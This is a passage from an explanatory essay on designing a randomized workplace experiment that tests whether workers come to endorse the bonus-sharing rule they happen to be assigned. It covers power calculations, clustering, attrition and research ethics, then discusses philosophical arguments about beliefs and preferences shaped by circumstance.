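| Month 7 | The bonus ends in half of the teams that have one | Everyone, just before the announcement |
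| A week, two months and a year later | The other teams keep their bonus rule | Everyone, including people who have left |

The task just before the month 6 session measures the tracking effect at the end of exposure. The answers after the session and in month 7 measure C, and the later answers measure P. Workers in the no-bonus teams also attend one of the two sessions, to show how the arguments affect people who have lived under neither rule.

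The arguments come before the withdrawal so that the company can measure their effect while every team still has its rule. With this order, the company can't tell whether the arguments would work better on people who have already lost their rule. To find out, it would have to postpone the session for some teams until after the bonus ended.

### How many workers the company needs

A gap as large as the invented one of 40 points would be easy to detect, with only about 21 people in each group if their answers were independent. But nobody has established how large the tracking effect is for an announced bonus rule, so the company should plan for a much smaller one. Suppose it wants to detect a difference between 55 percent endorsement under equal shares and 45 percent under proportional shares. The number of people needed in each group is

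n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages written as fractions. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 percent level, which means accepting a 5 percent risk of reporting a gap when there is none. The 0.84 gives the study 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it is real. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual answers vary. The result is 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 388 people per group.

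This treats every worker as an independent piece of evidence, but teammates share a supervisor and hear the same complaints. The intraclass correlation measures how alike they are. If it is 0.05, then 5 percent of the variation in answers is between teams and the rest is between people on the same team. The required number of people then grows by the design effect:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

where 20 is the size of a team. The company now needs 388 × 1.95, or about 757 people per group, which is 38 teams. With a third group that has no bonus, the study takes 114 teams and 2,280 workers.

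The correlation is a guess until the company has data. If it is 0.1, each group needs 57 teams. The baseline answers can provide a better estimate while there is still time to recruit more teams.

Adding teams helps more than making each team larger. A team of 20 is worth about 10 independent people, and a team of 40 is worth about 14. Assigning whole warehouses of 200 workers to a rule would keep the groups from talking to each other, but it would raise the design effect to 10.95 if the correlation is still 0.05. Each group would then need 22 warehouses, or 4,400 workers in total.

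### Detecting that a gap has shrunk

The company also wants to know whether the arguments or the withdrawal reduced the gap, and finding out would take far more people. If the arguments halved a 10-point gap, the company would have to detect a 5-point difference between the two gaps. If it used separate samples, it would need four, one for each combination of rule and discussion, and random error in all four would affect the result.

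The number of people needed per cell (one combination of rule and discussion) grows by a factor of 2/r², where r is the fraction of the gap that disappears. The factor includes a 2 because the comparison adds up the random error from four percentages instead of two, and it is divided by r² because an effect half as large takes four times as many people to detect. In an example from Data Colada, a blog about research methods, an effect falls by 70 percent, and detecting that drop takes about four times as many people per cell. If the gap halves, the factor is 8, so the company needs 388 × 8, or about 3,100 people per cell.

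That makes 12,400 people in total, 16 times the 776 needed to detect the original gap. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives the same multiple. An interaction is a difference between two effects, such as the difference between the gap with the arguments and the gap without them. With the same total number of people, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is twice as large for the interaction as for the original effect. If the interaction is also half the size of the original effect, a study with 80 percent power for the effect has only 10 percent power for the interaction.

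A statistically significant result from such a small study would also be misleading, because on average it would exaggerate the interaction more than threefold. If the company divided 776 workers among the four cells and got a significant result, the 10-point gap would typically seem to have fallen by about 17 points. The company might conclude that the arguments had reversed the gap when they had only halved it.

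Clustering increases the required sample size further if the samples consist of different teams, as they must in the withdrawal test. Each cell would then need about 300 teams. The company avoids this increase when testing the arguments because it compares people within the same teams.

### Asking the same people again

Asking the same workers before and after the arguments requires far fewer people than asking separate samples. With separate samples, someone who has always liked equal shares adds random variation to the comparison, because chance decides which sample she is in. If she answers both times, her lasting preference cancels out when the company subtracts one answer from the other.

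How much this helps depends on the correlation, ρ, between a person's two answers. Subtracting the first answer from the second multiplies the number of people needed per cell by 2(1 − ρ). If opinion is evenly divided and nine in ten workers would give the same answer twice, ρ is 0.8 and the number falls from 3,100 to 1,240. Another method is to predict the second answer from the first and compare how far the groups depart from the prediction. This multiplies the number by 1 − ρ², which lowers it to about 1,120 in this example. Prediction is safer when answers are unstable. If ρ were 0.3, it would still lower the number slightly, whereas subtraction would raise it to about 4,300 by adding the noise in the first answer to the noise in the second.

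The 76 teams with a bonus would provide only 380 workers per cell. With a correlation of 0.8, the company could reliably detect a change from the arguments only if it were at least about 9 points. That is nearly all of a 10-point gap, but less than a quarter of a 40-point one. For withdrawal, the smallest detectable change among the workers who discussed packaging would be at least 12 points. The study is therefore worth finishing only if the first stage finds a substantial gap, and the company should decide how large a gap it needs before the study begins.

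Asking people twice could change their answers. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, concluded that this is mostly not a problem in survey experiments and recommended repeated measurement whenever possible. But *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* points out that this conclusion rests on six experiments, all using convenience samples of fairly professional survey takers. The packers have more at stake than these respondents, and they do the fairness task twice in one day. A packer may repeat the morning's division to avoid looking inconsistent, which would make C too high. The company could have a random tenth of workers skip the task before the session and check whether the gap afterwards is smaller among them.

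### Too few teams

Researchers usually account for similarity among teammates by using a cluster-robust standard error, which estimates uncertainty from how much teams differ from one another. With few teams, this estimate is often too small, so chance differences look like real effects.

*When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* (MacKinnon, 2025) shows how serious this can be. MacKinnon used data on 627 female students in 12 economics classes, four of which had been introduced to successful women who had majored in economics. He repeatedly added a made-up treatment to the data, assigning it to different students each time. The most common test should have given a false positive 5 percent of the time, but it gave one 18.7 percent of the time. A version that recalculates the result with each class left out in turn reduced this to 9.3 percent. A form of the wild cluster bootstrap, which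 simulates many data sets in which the treatment has no effect, reduced it to 6.1 percent.

Many laboratory experiments on fairness have this problem because participants in a session influence one another. Falk and colleagues had 240 participants but only ten sessions. With 76 teams, the parcel company is much less affected. It could also use a simpler method from Billot et al. (2024), calculating the percentage of each team that endorses equal shares and then comparing those percentages with an ordinary t-test.

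All these methods are more reliable when teams are similar in size. MacKinnon warns that results are likely to be dreadful with 19 clusters of 500 people and one of 10,000, but that one very small cluster does little harm. A company that assigns rules by warehouse should therefore worry if one warehouse employs more people than all the others combined.

### Workers who leave

People who dislike their rule may quit, which can create a tracking effect even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people under each rule favor equal shares throughout. If 20 opponents of equal shares leave the equal-shares group and 20 supporters leave the proportional-shares group, support for equal shares among those who stay is 62.5 percent in the equal-shares group and 37.5 percent in the proportional-shares group, a gap of 25 points.

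Similar dropout rates are therefore no reassurance, since exactly 20 people left each group. The company will probably have to pay people who leave to keep answering questions. It can then calculate how much the people it failed to reach could change the result. Suppose that 90 percent of the equal-share group answer, and 60 percent of these endorse equal shares. In the other group, 95 percent answer, and 40 percent of these endorse equal shares. The gap among those who answer is 20 percentage points. If everyone missing from the equal-share group rejected equal shares and everyone missing from the other group endorsed them, the gap would be 11 points. If the missing people's opinions were reversed, it would be 26.

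Every extra questionnaire also gives people another reason to drop out. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* notes that the promised gains from repeated measurement assume that the design does not affect the sample size. If response rates are already falling, the company could skip the survey scheduled for two months after the withdrawal.

### Why swapping the rules does not save people

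If the company swaps the rules partway through, it may need fewer teams, because it can compare each team with itself. This works if the first rule no longer affects the teams by the time the company measures the effect of the second. Any remaining effect of the first rule is called carry-over.

Suppose support for equal shares is 70 percent in the teams that have them first and 30 percent in the others. After the swap, some of the first rule's effect remains, so support is 60 percent in the teams that now have equal shares and 40 percent in those that used to have them. The gap between teams under the two rules is 40 points before the swap and 20 after it. The average gap, 30 points, is neither the effect of living under one rule nor the amount of that effect that persists.

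Medical researchers often put a break between two treatments to let the first wear off. The parcel company can't know how long that break should be, because it is running the study partly to find out how quickly the effect wears off. It should therefore keep each team under one rule until the withdrawal, and calculate the tracking effect using only data from before the withdrawal.

### Small gaps and gaps of zero

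C and P are unreliable when the original tracking effect is small. With 38 teams per group, a 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points. If the gap after the arguments is 5 points, C is 0.5, but it would be 0.3 if the original gap was really 17 points and 1.7 if it was really 3, even before allowing for error in the second gap. The company should report the change in percentage points first, and give the ratio only with a range that reflects the uncertainty in both gaps, which can be calculated with Fieller's method. If the original gap could plausibly be zero, that range is unbounded, and the company should not report a ratio.

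Showing that a gap has closed is difficult too. Suppose the gap after withdrawal is 4 points with a margin of error of 7. This is not significantly different from zero, but the full 10 points could still remain. To claim that nothing important remains, the company needs an equivalence test. It decides in advance what gap would be too small to matter, say 5 points either way, and checks whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies within those limits. If the true gap is zero, the test needs about 1,700 people per group for 80 percent power, or about 3,300 after allowing for teams.

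The limits should depend on the original gap. Ruling out a remaining gap of more than five points would show that a 40-point gap had almost disappeared, but only that a 10-point gap had shrunk by at least half.

### Reading the results

The numbers in this table are invented. C comes from workers who still have their rule, and P from workers who discussed packaging.

| Pattern | T | C | P | What it supports |
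|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracking | 2 points | Not calculated | Not calculated | The assigned rule made little difference to what people endorse |
| Tracking closes after arguments | 40 points | 0.1 | 0.8 | Exposure produced a lasting difference, but mostly among people who had not considered the arguments |
| Tracking vanishes on withdrawal | 40 points | 0.9 | 0.05 | People endorse their rule while it is in force, even against objections, and stop when it ends |
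| Tracking survives both | 40 points | 0.9 | 0.85 | Exposure gave people a view that outlasts the rule and withstands the arguments |

Endorsement that does not track exposure is evidence against habituation only if the exposure was strong enough to produce it. Six months may be too short, or pay may have been nearly the same under both rules. If an equivalence test rules out a gap in endorsement of more than 5 points and the pay records show clear differences between the rules, the company can conclude that six months under these rules did not make people favor them. This may not hold for people who have lived under one rule for thirty years.

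If the equal-share and proportional-share teams differ in their support for equal shares, and the gap closes after they hear the arguments, that is the best evidence that their endorsement was habituated and unreflective, provided that the arguments were balanced and the workers were not trying to please the researchers. The no-bonus teams help to show which teams' endorsement came from habit. Suppose that 60 percent of the no-bonus teams' members endorse equal shares both before and after the arguments, while support moves from 70 to 62 percent in the equal-share teams and from 30 to 58 percent in the proportional-share teams. Both groups have then moved toward the view of people who never had a bonus, and most of the movement was in the proportional-share teams.

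When tracking disappears on withdrawal, the high C should be treated as weak evidence. Workers may have endorsed whatever rule was in force, or they may have had a good reason that applied only while the team shared a bonus. Even in a large sample, this pattern fits both explanations.

Tracking that survives both tests is ambiguous as well, and here the workers who heard the arguments and then lost their bonus are especially useful. Suppose the gaps two months after the withdrawal are as follows:

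| Session | Bonus kept | Bonus ended |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging waste | 40 points | 34 points |
| Arguments about bonus rules | 36 points | 12 points |

Alone, the arguments left 90 percent of the gap and the withdrawal left 85 percent. If each had the same proportional effect regardless of the other, about 31 points would remain among workers who experienced both, but only 12 do. Living under the rule seems to have helped people resist the arguments, perhaps because teammates kept reminding them of its advantages. Two separate studies, one with arguments and one with withdrawal, would both have found robust endorsement and missed the larger combined effect.

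If the last figure were 31 points, the endorsement would look much more secure, although it could still be a habit that people had learned to defend.

### Consent, deception and pay

Packers depend on the company for their income, so they may feel unable to refuse. An outside organization should ask for their consent before the draw and describe every possible outcome, including getting no bonus and losing one. Managers should never learn who declined. If packers could decide after learning which rule they had been assigned, fast packers might refuse equal shares and slow packers might refuse proportional ones, which would undo the random assignment.

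A worker who skips the questionnaires still has to live under her team's rule. The company could include only teams in which everyone agrees, but this would leave out the teams with the strongest opponents. Letting objectors move to a team outside the study before the draw is fairer to the other members, although the results will still apply only to people willing to take part.

Workers can't give fully informed consent without learning the hypothesis, but a worker who knows researchers are checking whether she merely gets used to her rule may start monitoring her own opinions. The organization can say the study concerns opinions about pay, tell people it is holding back some details, and explain the rest at the end. Experimental economists have a strong norm against deception, but many distinguish leaving out a hypothesis from saying something false.

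Several fairness experiments, including Trump's anagram contest and Margalit and Raviv's job assignments, used deception. The parcel company does not need to, because the four strangers in the fairness task can be real packers and the company can pay out one division chosen at random. Lying would also be risky in a study that lasts more than a year and a half, since workers who discovered one lie might stop believing the instructions.

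Telling workers that the rule was permanent would be a lie too, because the company plans to end it in half of the teams. The company should say from the start that a draw in the seventh month will decide which teams keep their bonus. This may weaken the exposure, since people who know that a rule might end have less reason to get used to it. But slightly underestimating habituation is better than misleading people about their future income.

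The rules also cost some people money. Suppose the bonus averages $100 a month, and proportional shares would give a fast packer $130 and a slow one $70. Over seven months, a fast packer on an equal-share team would get $210 less than under proportional shares, and a slow packer on a proportional-share team would get $210 less than under equal shares. The company could refund these differences, but if it promised to do so in advance, the choice of rule would no longer affect anyone's total pay. If it instead refunded them without notice after the last survey, people would end up better off than they expected, but the company would have asked them to accept a loss it didn't intend to impose.

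The bonus should at least be new money, so that nobody's pay falls below what it was before the study. Teams without a bonus should also receive something once the surveys are over. A flat $100 for each month would follow the equal-share rule, but it would come too late to influence anyone's answers.

Withdrawing the bonus can harm workers even though the money was new. A packer who has had an extra $100 a month since January may have signed a lease that depends on it, and teams that lose the bonus give up an average of $1,200 per person over the following year. The company should remind workers of the draw well before it happens and compensate them after the final survey. Monthly compensation would keep a bonus in place, and the company would have to divide it by some rule. If workers start falling behind on rent or resigning in large numbers, the company should restore the payments early,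 even though this ends the withdrawal test.

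## Whether an endorsement is discredited by having come from exposure

Suppose the parcel company finds its 40-point tracking effect and publishes it. A packer on an equal-share team has spent months telling new colleagues that equal shares are fair. One of them now replies that her approval shows nothing, because she would have thought otherwise if the lottery had put her on a proportional-share team. Written out in full, his argument is:

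1. If the packer had lived under proportional shares, she would not have endorsed equal shares.
2. If her endorsement depends on which rule she happened to get, it does not depend on which rule is fair.
3. If it does not depend on which rule is fair, it is no evidence that equal shares are fair.
4. Her endorsement is therefore no evidence that equal shares are fair.

Equal shares may still be fair even if the packer's approval doesn't show that they are, and she may have other evidence for them. The argument also applies to people who approve of proportional shares because they live under them, so it favors neither rule.

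### How many people the argument covers

A tracking effect is measured across groups, so it can give only a probability that the colleague's claim is true of one packer. With support for equal shares at 70 percent on equal-share teams and 30 percent on proportional-share teams, and assuming nobody turns against the rule they have, about 40 in every 100 workers would endorse whichever rule their team had, and 30 would endorse equal shares either way. Of every 70 workers on equal-share teams who endorse their rule, 40 would not have endorsed it on the other teams, so the claim about the packer has a 57 percent chance of being true. The chance is lower if she divided the strangers' bonus equally before the draw, though she might still have changed her mind under proportional shares.

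The same problem applies to the 30 who would endorse equal shares either way. The lottery changed only six months of their lives, and they may have learned to split things equally from parents who could have taught them a different rule just as successfully.

The step from independence to "no evidence" is the most secure part of the argument. *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily* defines what it is to regard a belief as arbitrary: thinking that you were as likely to form it if it was false as if it was true. In symbols, where p is the claim that equal shares are fairer,

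Pr(I come to believe p | p) = Pr(I come to believe p | not p)

By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of p by the probability of that evidence if p is true, divided by its probability if p is false. Here the ratio is 1, so learning that the packer believes p should not change anyone's odds.

*Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily* also asks why someone who cares about truth should mind forming a belief this way, since a coin flip has an even chance of producing a true one. The answer depends on how she measures accuracy. One common measure penalizes her by the square of the distance between her confidence in a claim and the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a worker is 50 percent confident before the draw that equal shares are fairer. If she stays there, her penalty is 0.25. If she expects to become 80 percent confident in whichever rule she gets,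 her penalty is equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.64, which averages 0.34, so she should prefer to keep her original confidence. By the same reasoning, a worker who was already 70 percent confident should prefer to stay at 70, so she can take the argument seriously without becoming neutral.

The remaining claim is that if an endorsement depends on which rule is in force, it cannot also depend on which rule is fair. The lottery can't establish this, because it varied which rule people had but not which rule was fair. Most of the philosophical dispute is about this claim.

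### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* takes its title from the fable of a starving fox who cannot reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green. Elster asked what utilitarians, who judge arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants, should say about the fox. The fox believes he loses nothing by going without the grapes, but he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he won't get them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people adjust to what is available.

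The same circularity arises if the company defends equal shares by citing the approval of 80 percent of the people under them. If the rule produced the approval, the company could have defended another rule the same way. In the extreme case, as Elster argued, people who adapted to anything would be satisfied with any policy, so a utilitarian could not use their satisfaction to choose between policies.

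In Elster's account, though, the adjustment happens unconsciously and relieves the discomfort of wanting something unattainable, as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains. This could describe a fast packer on an equal-share team who decides that bonuses for speed are vulgar, but not a slow packer who gains $30 a month from equal shares and comes to think them fair, or a salaried clerk who comes to approve of a rule that never affected him. To attribute the tracking effect to sour grapes, the company would have to find it among the people who lose money under their rule.

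Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), rejects the idea that adaptation is a defect in itself. She counts a person's preference as inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with that person's basic flourishing, if the person formed it in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and if they might give it up after scrutinizing it and living in better conditions. A malnourished woman who thinks it right that her husband eats first may meet all three criteria. A packer who has got used to equal bonuses probably meets none, since neither bonus rule threatens anyone's basic welfare. But Khader was asking when outsiders have grounds to try to change what people want. A harmless preference that gives them no such grounds can still fail to be evidence that the arrangement behind it is fair.

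### Oxford and Harvard

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen raised the problem for beliefs, rather than wants, in the lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*. In 1961 he chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard because moving from Montreal to Europe seemed more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to distinguish analytic truths, which are true by virtue of meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried"), from synthetic ones, which are not. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. O. Quine, denied that this distinction existed. Cohen worked through Quine's arguments and decided they were bad. But he noticed that most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard rejected the distinction, and he could not believe this was an accident.

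Cohen turned the worry into a general argument. It is irrational to believe one thing over a rival when you know you lack good reason to, and you lack good reason unless you can justifiably think your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival. Many people can see that they hold one view instead of another because of their upbringing, not because they have better grounds, so their beliefs are irrational. Cohen was not sure the argument was sound, and Boot calls it fallacious in an essay also titled *Paradoxes of Conviction*.

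Cohen imagined identical twins, one raised Presbyterian and the other Catholic, who realize that each would have had the other's religion if they had changed places. He thought a hypothetical twin should be as troubling as a real one. The parcel company's packers have something between the two. None has a twin on the other teams, but the lottery made the two groups alike on average, so a packer can see how people like her turned out in the other group. This is better evidence than Cohen had, because students choose their universities, and some may have gone to Harvard because they already found Quine persuasive.

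One reply is that the packer understands equal shares better than outsiders do, because she has seen fast workers teach slow ones and has heard better arguments than a critic on another team would expect. Cohen thought this reply failed, because he could be fairly sure that Harvard students had heard an equally deep case for the other side. The packer likewise has good reason to think that someone on a proportional-share team has seen things that she hasn't.

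But he did not think that every belief due to upbringing is discredited. Someone raised to believe that the earth is round might have believed it flat if they had grown up among people who thought so. This need not bother them, because their grounds are overwhelmingly better than those of people who think it flat. An endorsement can therefore depend on both a person's history and the truth, provided that the history gave them the better grounds.

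### When a cause is also a reason

In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief. Similarly, a packer might say that she endorses equal shares because she worked under them and saw that nobody hoarded the easy parcels. Her colleague has correctly identified the cause of her view but has not shown that it is a bad reason.

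Some philosophers go further and say that the origin of a belief never matters. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, objects to Ronald Dworkin's suggestion that people with good reasons for a belief can count it as luck that their upbringing led them to it. She argues that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence of error. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, even though what the hypnotist did has no bearing on which city is the capital.

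In Vavova's main example, you take part in an experiment and conclude from some data that pet therapy helps elderly patients. The experimenters then reveal that they showed half the participants hidden cues that made them misread the data, and they won't say which half. You can't reason that pet therapy works, that you believe it does, and that you were therefore in the other half, because this assumes that the belief in question is true. Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason to think they are mistaken, where this reason is independent of the belief and the arguments for it.

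By this principle, the packer should become less confident. Leaving aside her views about bonuses, she knows that the two groups started out alike, that neither was better placed to judge, and that they now divide the same four strangers' money differently. If there is one right answer, at least one group is wrong, and she has no independent reason to think it is the other one. She would have such a reason if, for example, charismatic managers had praised proportional shares every morning while nobody had praised equal shares. Vavova makes a similar point about Cohen, who could have worried less if Quine had been a captivating teacher and his Oxford counterpart a dull one.

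White is more skeptical of the worry. As Vavova reports, he argues that learning where a belief came from is troubling only because it reveals that other sensible people disagree. He also warns that if people had to prove their reliability on independent grounds, they would have to give up nearly everything they believe. Vavova's principle avoids that result because it requires positive evidence of error rather than proof of reliability. She answers his point about disagreement by arguing that disagreements have different causes. Two people may get different sums because one made a slip, but an influence such as bias can affect a whole set of judgments. The company's lottery adds to her case by showing that the assigned rule caused much of the disagreement.

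The packer could deny that there is one right answer. Brian Barry raised a similar objection to Cohen. He argued that two people can agree about a play's strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently, and so rate the play differently without either being irrational. Two packers could likewise agree on all the facts but weigh luck and effort differently. Cohen replied that each playgoer can comfortably persist only if he thinks his own judgment is better. If both admit that only their backgrounds separate them, it is odd for them to go on insisting. A packer who sides with Barry can keep her view, but she can hardly tell the other teams that they are wrong.

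### Learning to be just, and institutions that win support

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people become just by doing just things, as they become builders by building, and that they need to have been brought up in good habits to learn anything from lectures about justice. On this view, good judgment about justice depends partly on habit. A packer who has shared a bonus for six months may have learned to notice who helps others and who only looks busy. If so, her experience of living under the rule makes her opinion of it worth more than that of an outsider who has read a summary.

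However, Aristotle also observed that playing the lyre produces both good and bad lyre players. Similarly, practice under a bad rule could train people to overlook what is wrong with it. On his view, exposure could have improved the packer's judgment, but the view gives no reason to think it did in her case. The company could look for independent evidence of better judgment, for example by asking both groups to predict how long various orders will take or how often colleagues will need help, and comparing the answers with the records. Better predictions would show that a group had learned something relevant, though they would not prove that it was right about fairness.

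John Rawls made a similar point about institutions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that a conception of justice should be stable, meaning that people who grow up under institutions based on it should acquire a sense of justice that makes them want to support those institutions. He thought this happens largely through reciprocity, as people come to care about those who have plainly treated them well. On this view, a just rule should have a positive tracking effect. If workers lived under a fair bonus rule for years and became no fonder of it, that would count against the rule.

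This is a good objection to the view that a tracking effect discredits a rule. But it does not make the endorsement evidence for the rule again, because unjust institutions can also produce their own support, and a survey of their supporters might look the same. Rawls argued for his principles on other grounds before asking whether they would be stable, and he did not claim that support alone makes institutions just. He also wanted people to understand the justification for the principles they had been brought up to accept, and a company that only repeats its rule every month does not explain why the rule is fair. He was writing about the main institutions of a society and their effects on people from childhood, so a six-month bonus scheme is at best a very small model of his case.

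Rawls also treated stability as a matter of degree and claimed that his principles would generate stronger support than utilitarianism would. If so, whether people come to support the rule they live under matters less than whether some rules gain more support this way than others.

### Symmetrical and asymmetrical tracking

The packer's best answer to her colleague is that living under equal shares taught her something in their favor. The best evidence against that answer would be that living under any rule has the same effect. To compare the two possibilities, the company could swap the rules in some additional teams after six months. These invented results show support for equal shares:

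| Pattern | Order of the rules | After the first rule | After the second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical | Equal, then proportional | 70% | 30% |
| Symmetrical | Proportional, then equal | 30% | 70% |
| Asymmetrical | Equal, then proportional | 70% | 74% |
| Asymmetrical | Proportional, then equal | 30% | 76% |

After the first six months, the tracking effect is 40 points in both patterns, so a study that ended then could not distinguish them. In the symmetrical pattern, workers endorse whichever rule they currently have. In the asymmetrical pattern, about three-quarters of those who have lived under both rules endorse equal shares, including people now under proportional shares. Habituation to the current rule would have made those people more likely to endorse proportional shares.

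The asymmetrical pattern therefore gives some support to equal shares. John Stuart Mill proposed a comparable test in *Utilitarianism*, where he argued that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by almost everyone who knows both. But people who know both rules may agree for reasons unrelated to fairness. Suppose three packers on a team handle 80 parcels a day and the fourth handles 160. The average is 100, so three of the four earn more under equal shares, and self-interest alone could lead a large majority to prefer them. The company should check whether the fastest packers settle on equal shares too. Equal shares may also be easier to get used to, because they are simple and most people have shared food that way since childhood. In the Zurich minimum-wage experiment by Falk and colleagues, the median reservation wage stayed well above its original level after the minimum wage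 was removed, perhaps because people get used to higher pay more easily than to lower pay. That asymmetry would concern what people feel entitled to and would not show that the higher wage was fairer.

Exposure may have supplied reasons even when the tracking is symmetrical, because each group may have seen real evidence for its own rule and none for the other. The packer then has good reasons but only half of the evidence she needs, which is the situation that worried Cohen. She should be less confident until she has heard the other half. If the groups agree once everyone has seen the results of both rules, their shared view is a better guide than either earlier view. If they still disagree as much as before, the colleague's argument becomes much stronger, although the groups may also have come to weigh the same facts differently.

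### Reflective endorsement as a standard

If origins are so hard to assess, perhaps what matters is whether the packer stands by her view once she examines it. Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of what this involves in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires about which of their desires should move them. An unwilling addict wants a drug but doesn't want that craving to govern what he does, so in Frankfurt's view the craving is in an important sense not his own. The packer could likewise ask herself whether she wants her inclination toward equal division to decide how she treats people. If she does, the inclination is hers. Frankfurt did not think it mattered how she had acquired it, so an endorsement that began as habit could easily pass this test.

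Christine Korsgaard set a more demanding standard in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argued that people can step back from any impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act, and that moral claims have authority over us only if they survive this questioning. She also held that our confidence in a moral claim must survive knowing why we really accept it. The packer therefore has to consider both the case for equal shares and the fact that she probably accepts them because of a lottery.

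Once its other measurements are finished, the company can test this by giving a random half of each group a short summary of the draw and the 40-point gap. The other half would read an equally long summary of findings about packaging. If the gap falls to 15 points among those who read about the tracking effect and stays at 40 among the rest, many workers were unwilling to stand by their view once they knew where it came from. Some may only have taken the summary as a hint about how to answer, and a survey presented as unrelated could reveal this. Workers who keep their view may have good reasons for it, or they may just be stubborn.

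The usual objection to both philosophers is that reflection has to start from attitudes a person already has. The packer may defend equal shares by saying that luck should not decide what people earn, but six months on an equal-share team may also be why she thinks so. Gary Watson raised a version of this objection against Frankfurt in *Free Agency* (1975), asking why desires about desires should have any special authority, since they are desires too and a person can question them in turn. Cohen's argument already allowed for reflection, since the beliefs that troubled him were ones that people had examined and kept, and he had examined Quine's case himself.

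Nobody can reflect without relying on some beliefs, so it would be unreasonable to ask the packer to set all of hers aside. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose other beliefs all rest on his belief in the analytic–synthetic distinction. If he sets that belief aside, he has no beliefs left for judging whether it is mistaken. Most people, though, can question one belief while relying on others that the suspected influence did not affect.

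The company's lottery makes those beliefs unusually easy to identify, because nothing the packer thought before the draw can have come from the bonus rule. In the baseline survey, the company could ask workers how far they agree with general claims, such as that luck should not affect pay or that extra effort deserves a reward, and ask again after six months. Suppose the packer already thought that luck should not affect pay, and later learned from the shelf assignments how much luck affects output. She can then defend equal shares with a principle that the rule did not give her and a fact that anyone can check. If she adopted the principle only after joining the team, her defense depends on the same influence as the view it is meant to support. This check covers only what the lottery assigned, so it can't show whether her older principles came from an upbringing that could just as easily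 have taught her the opposite.
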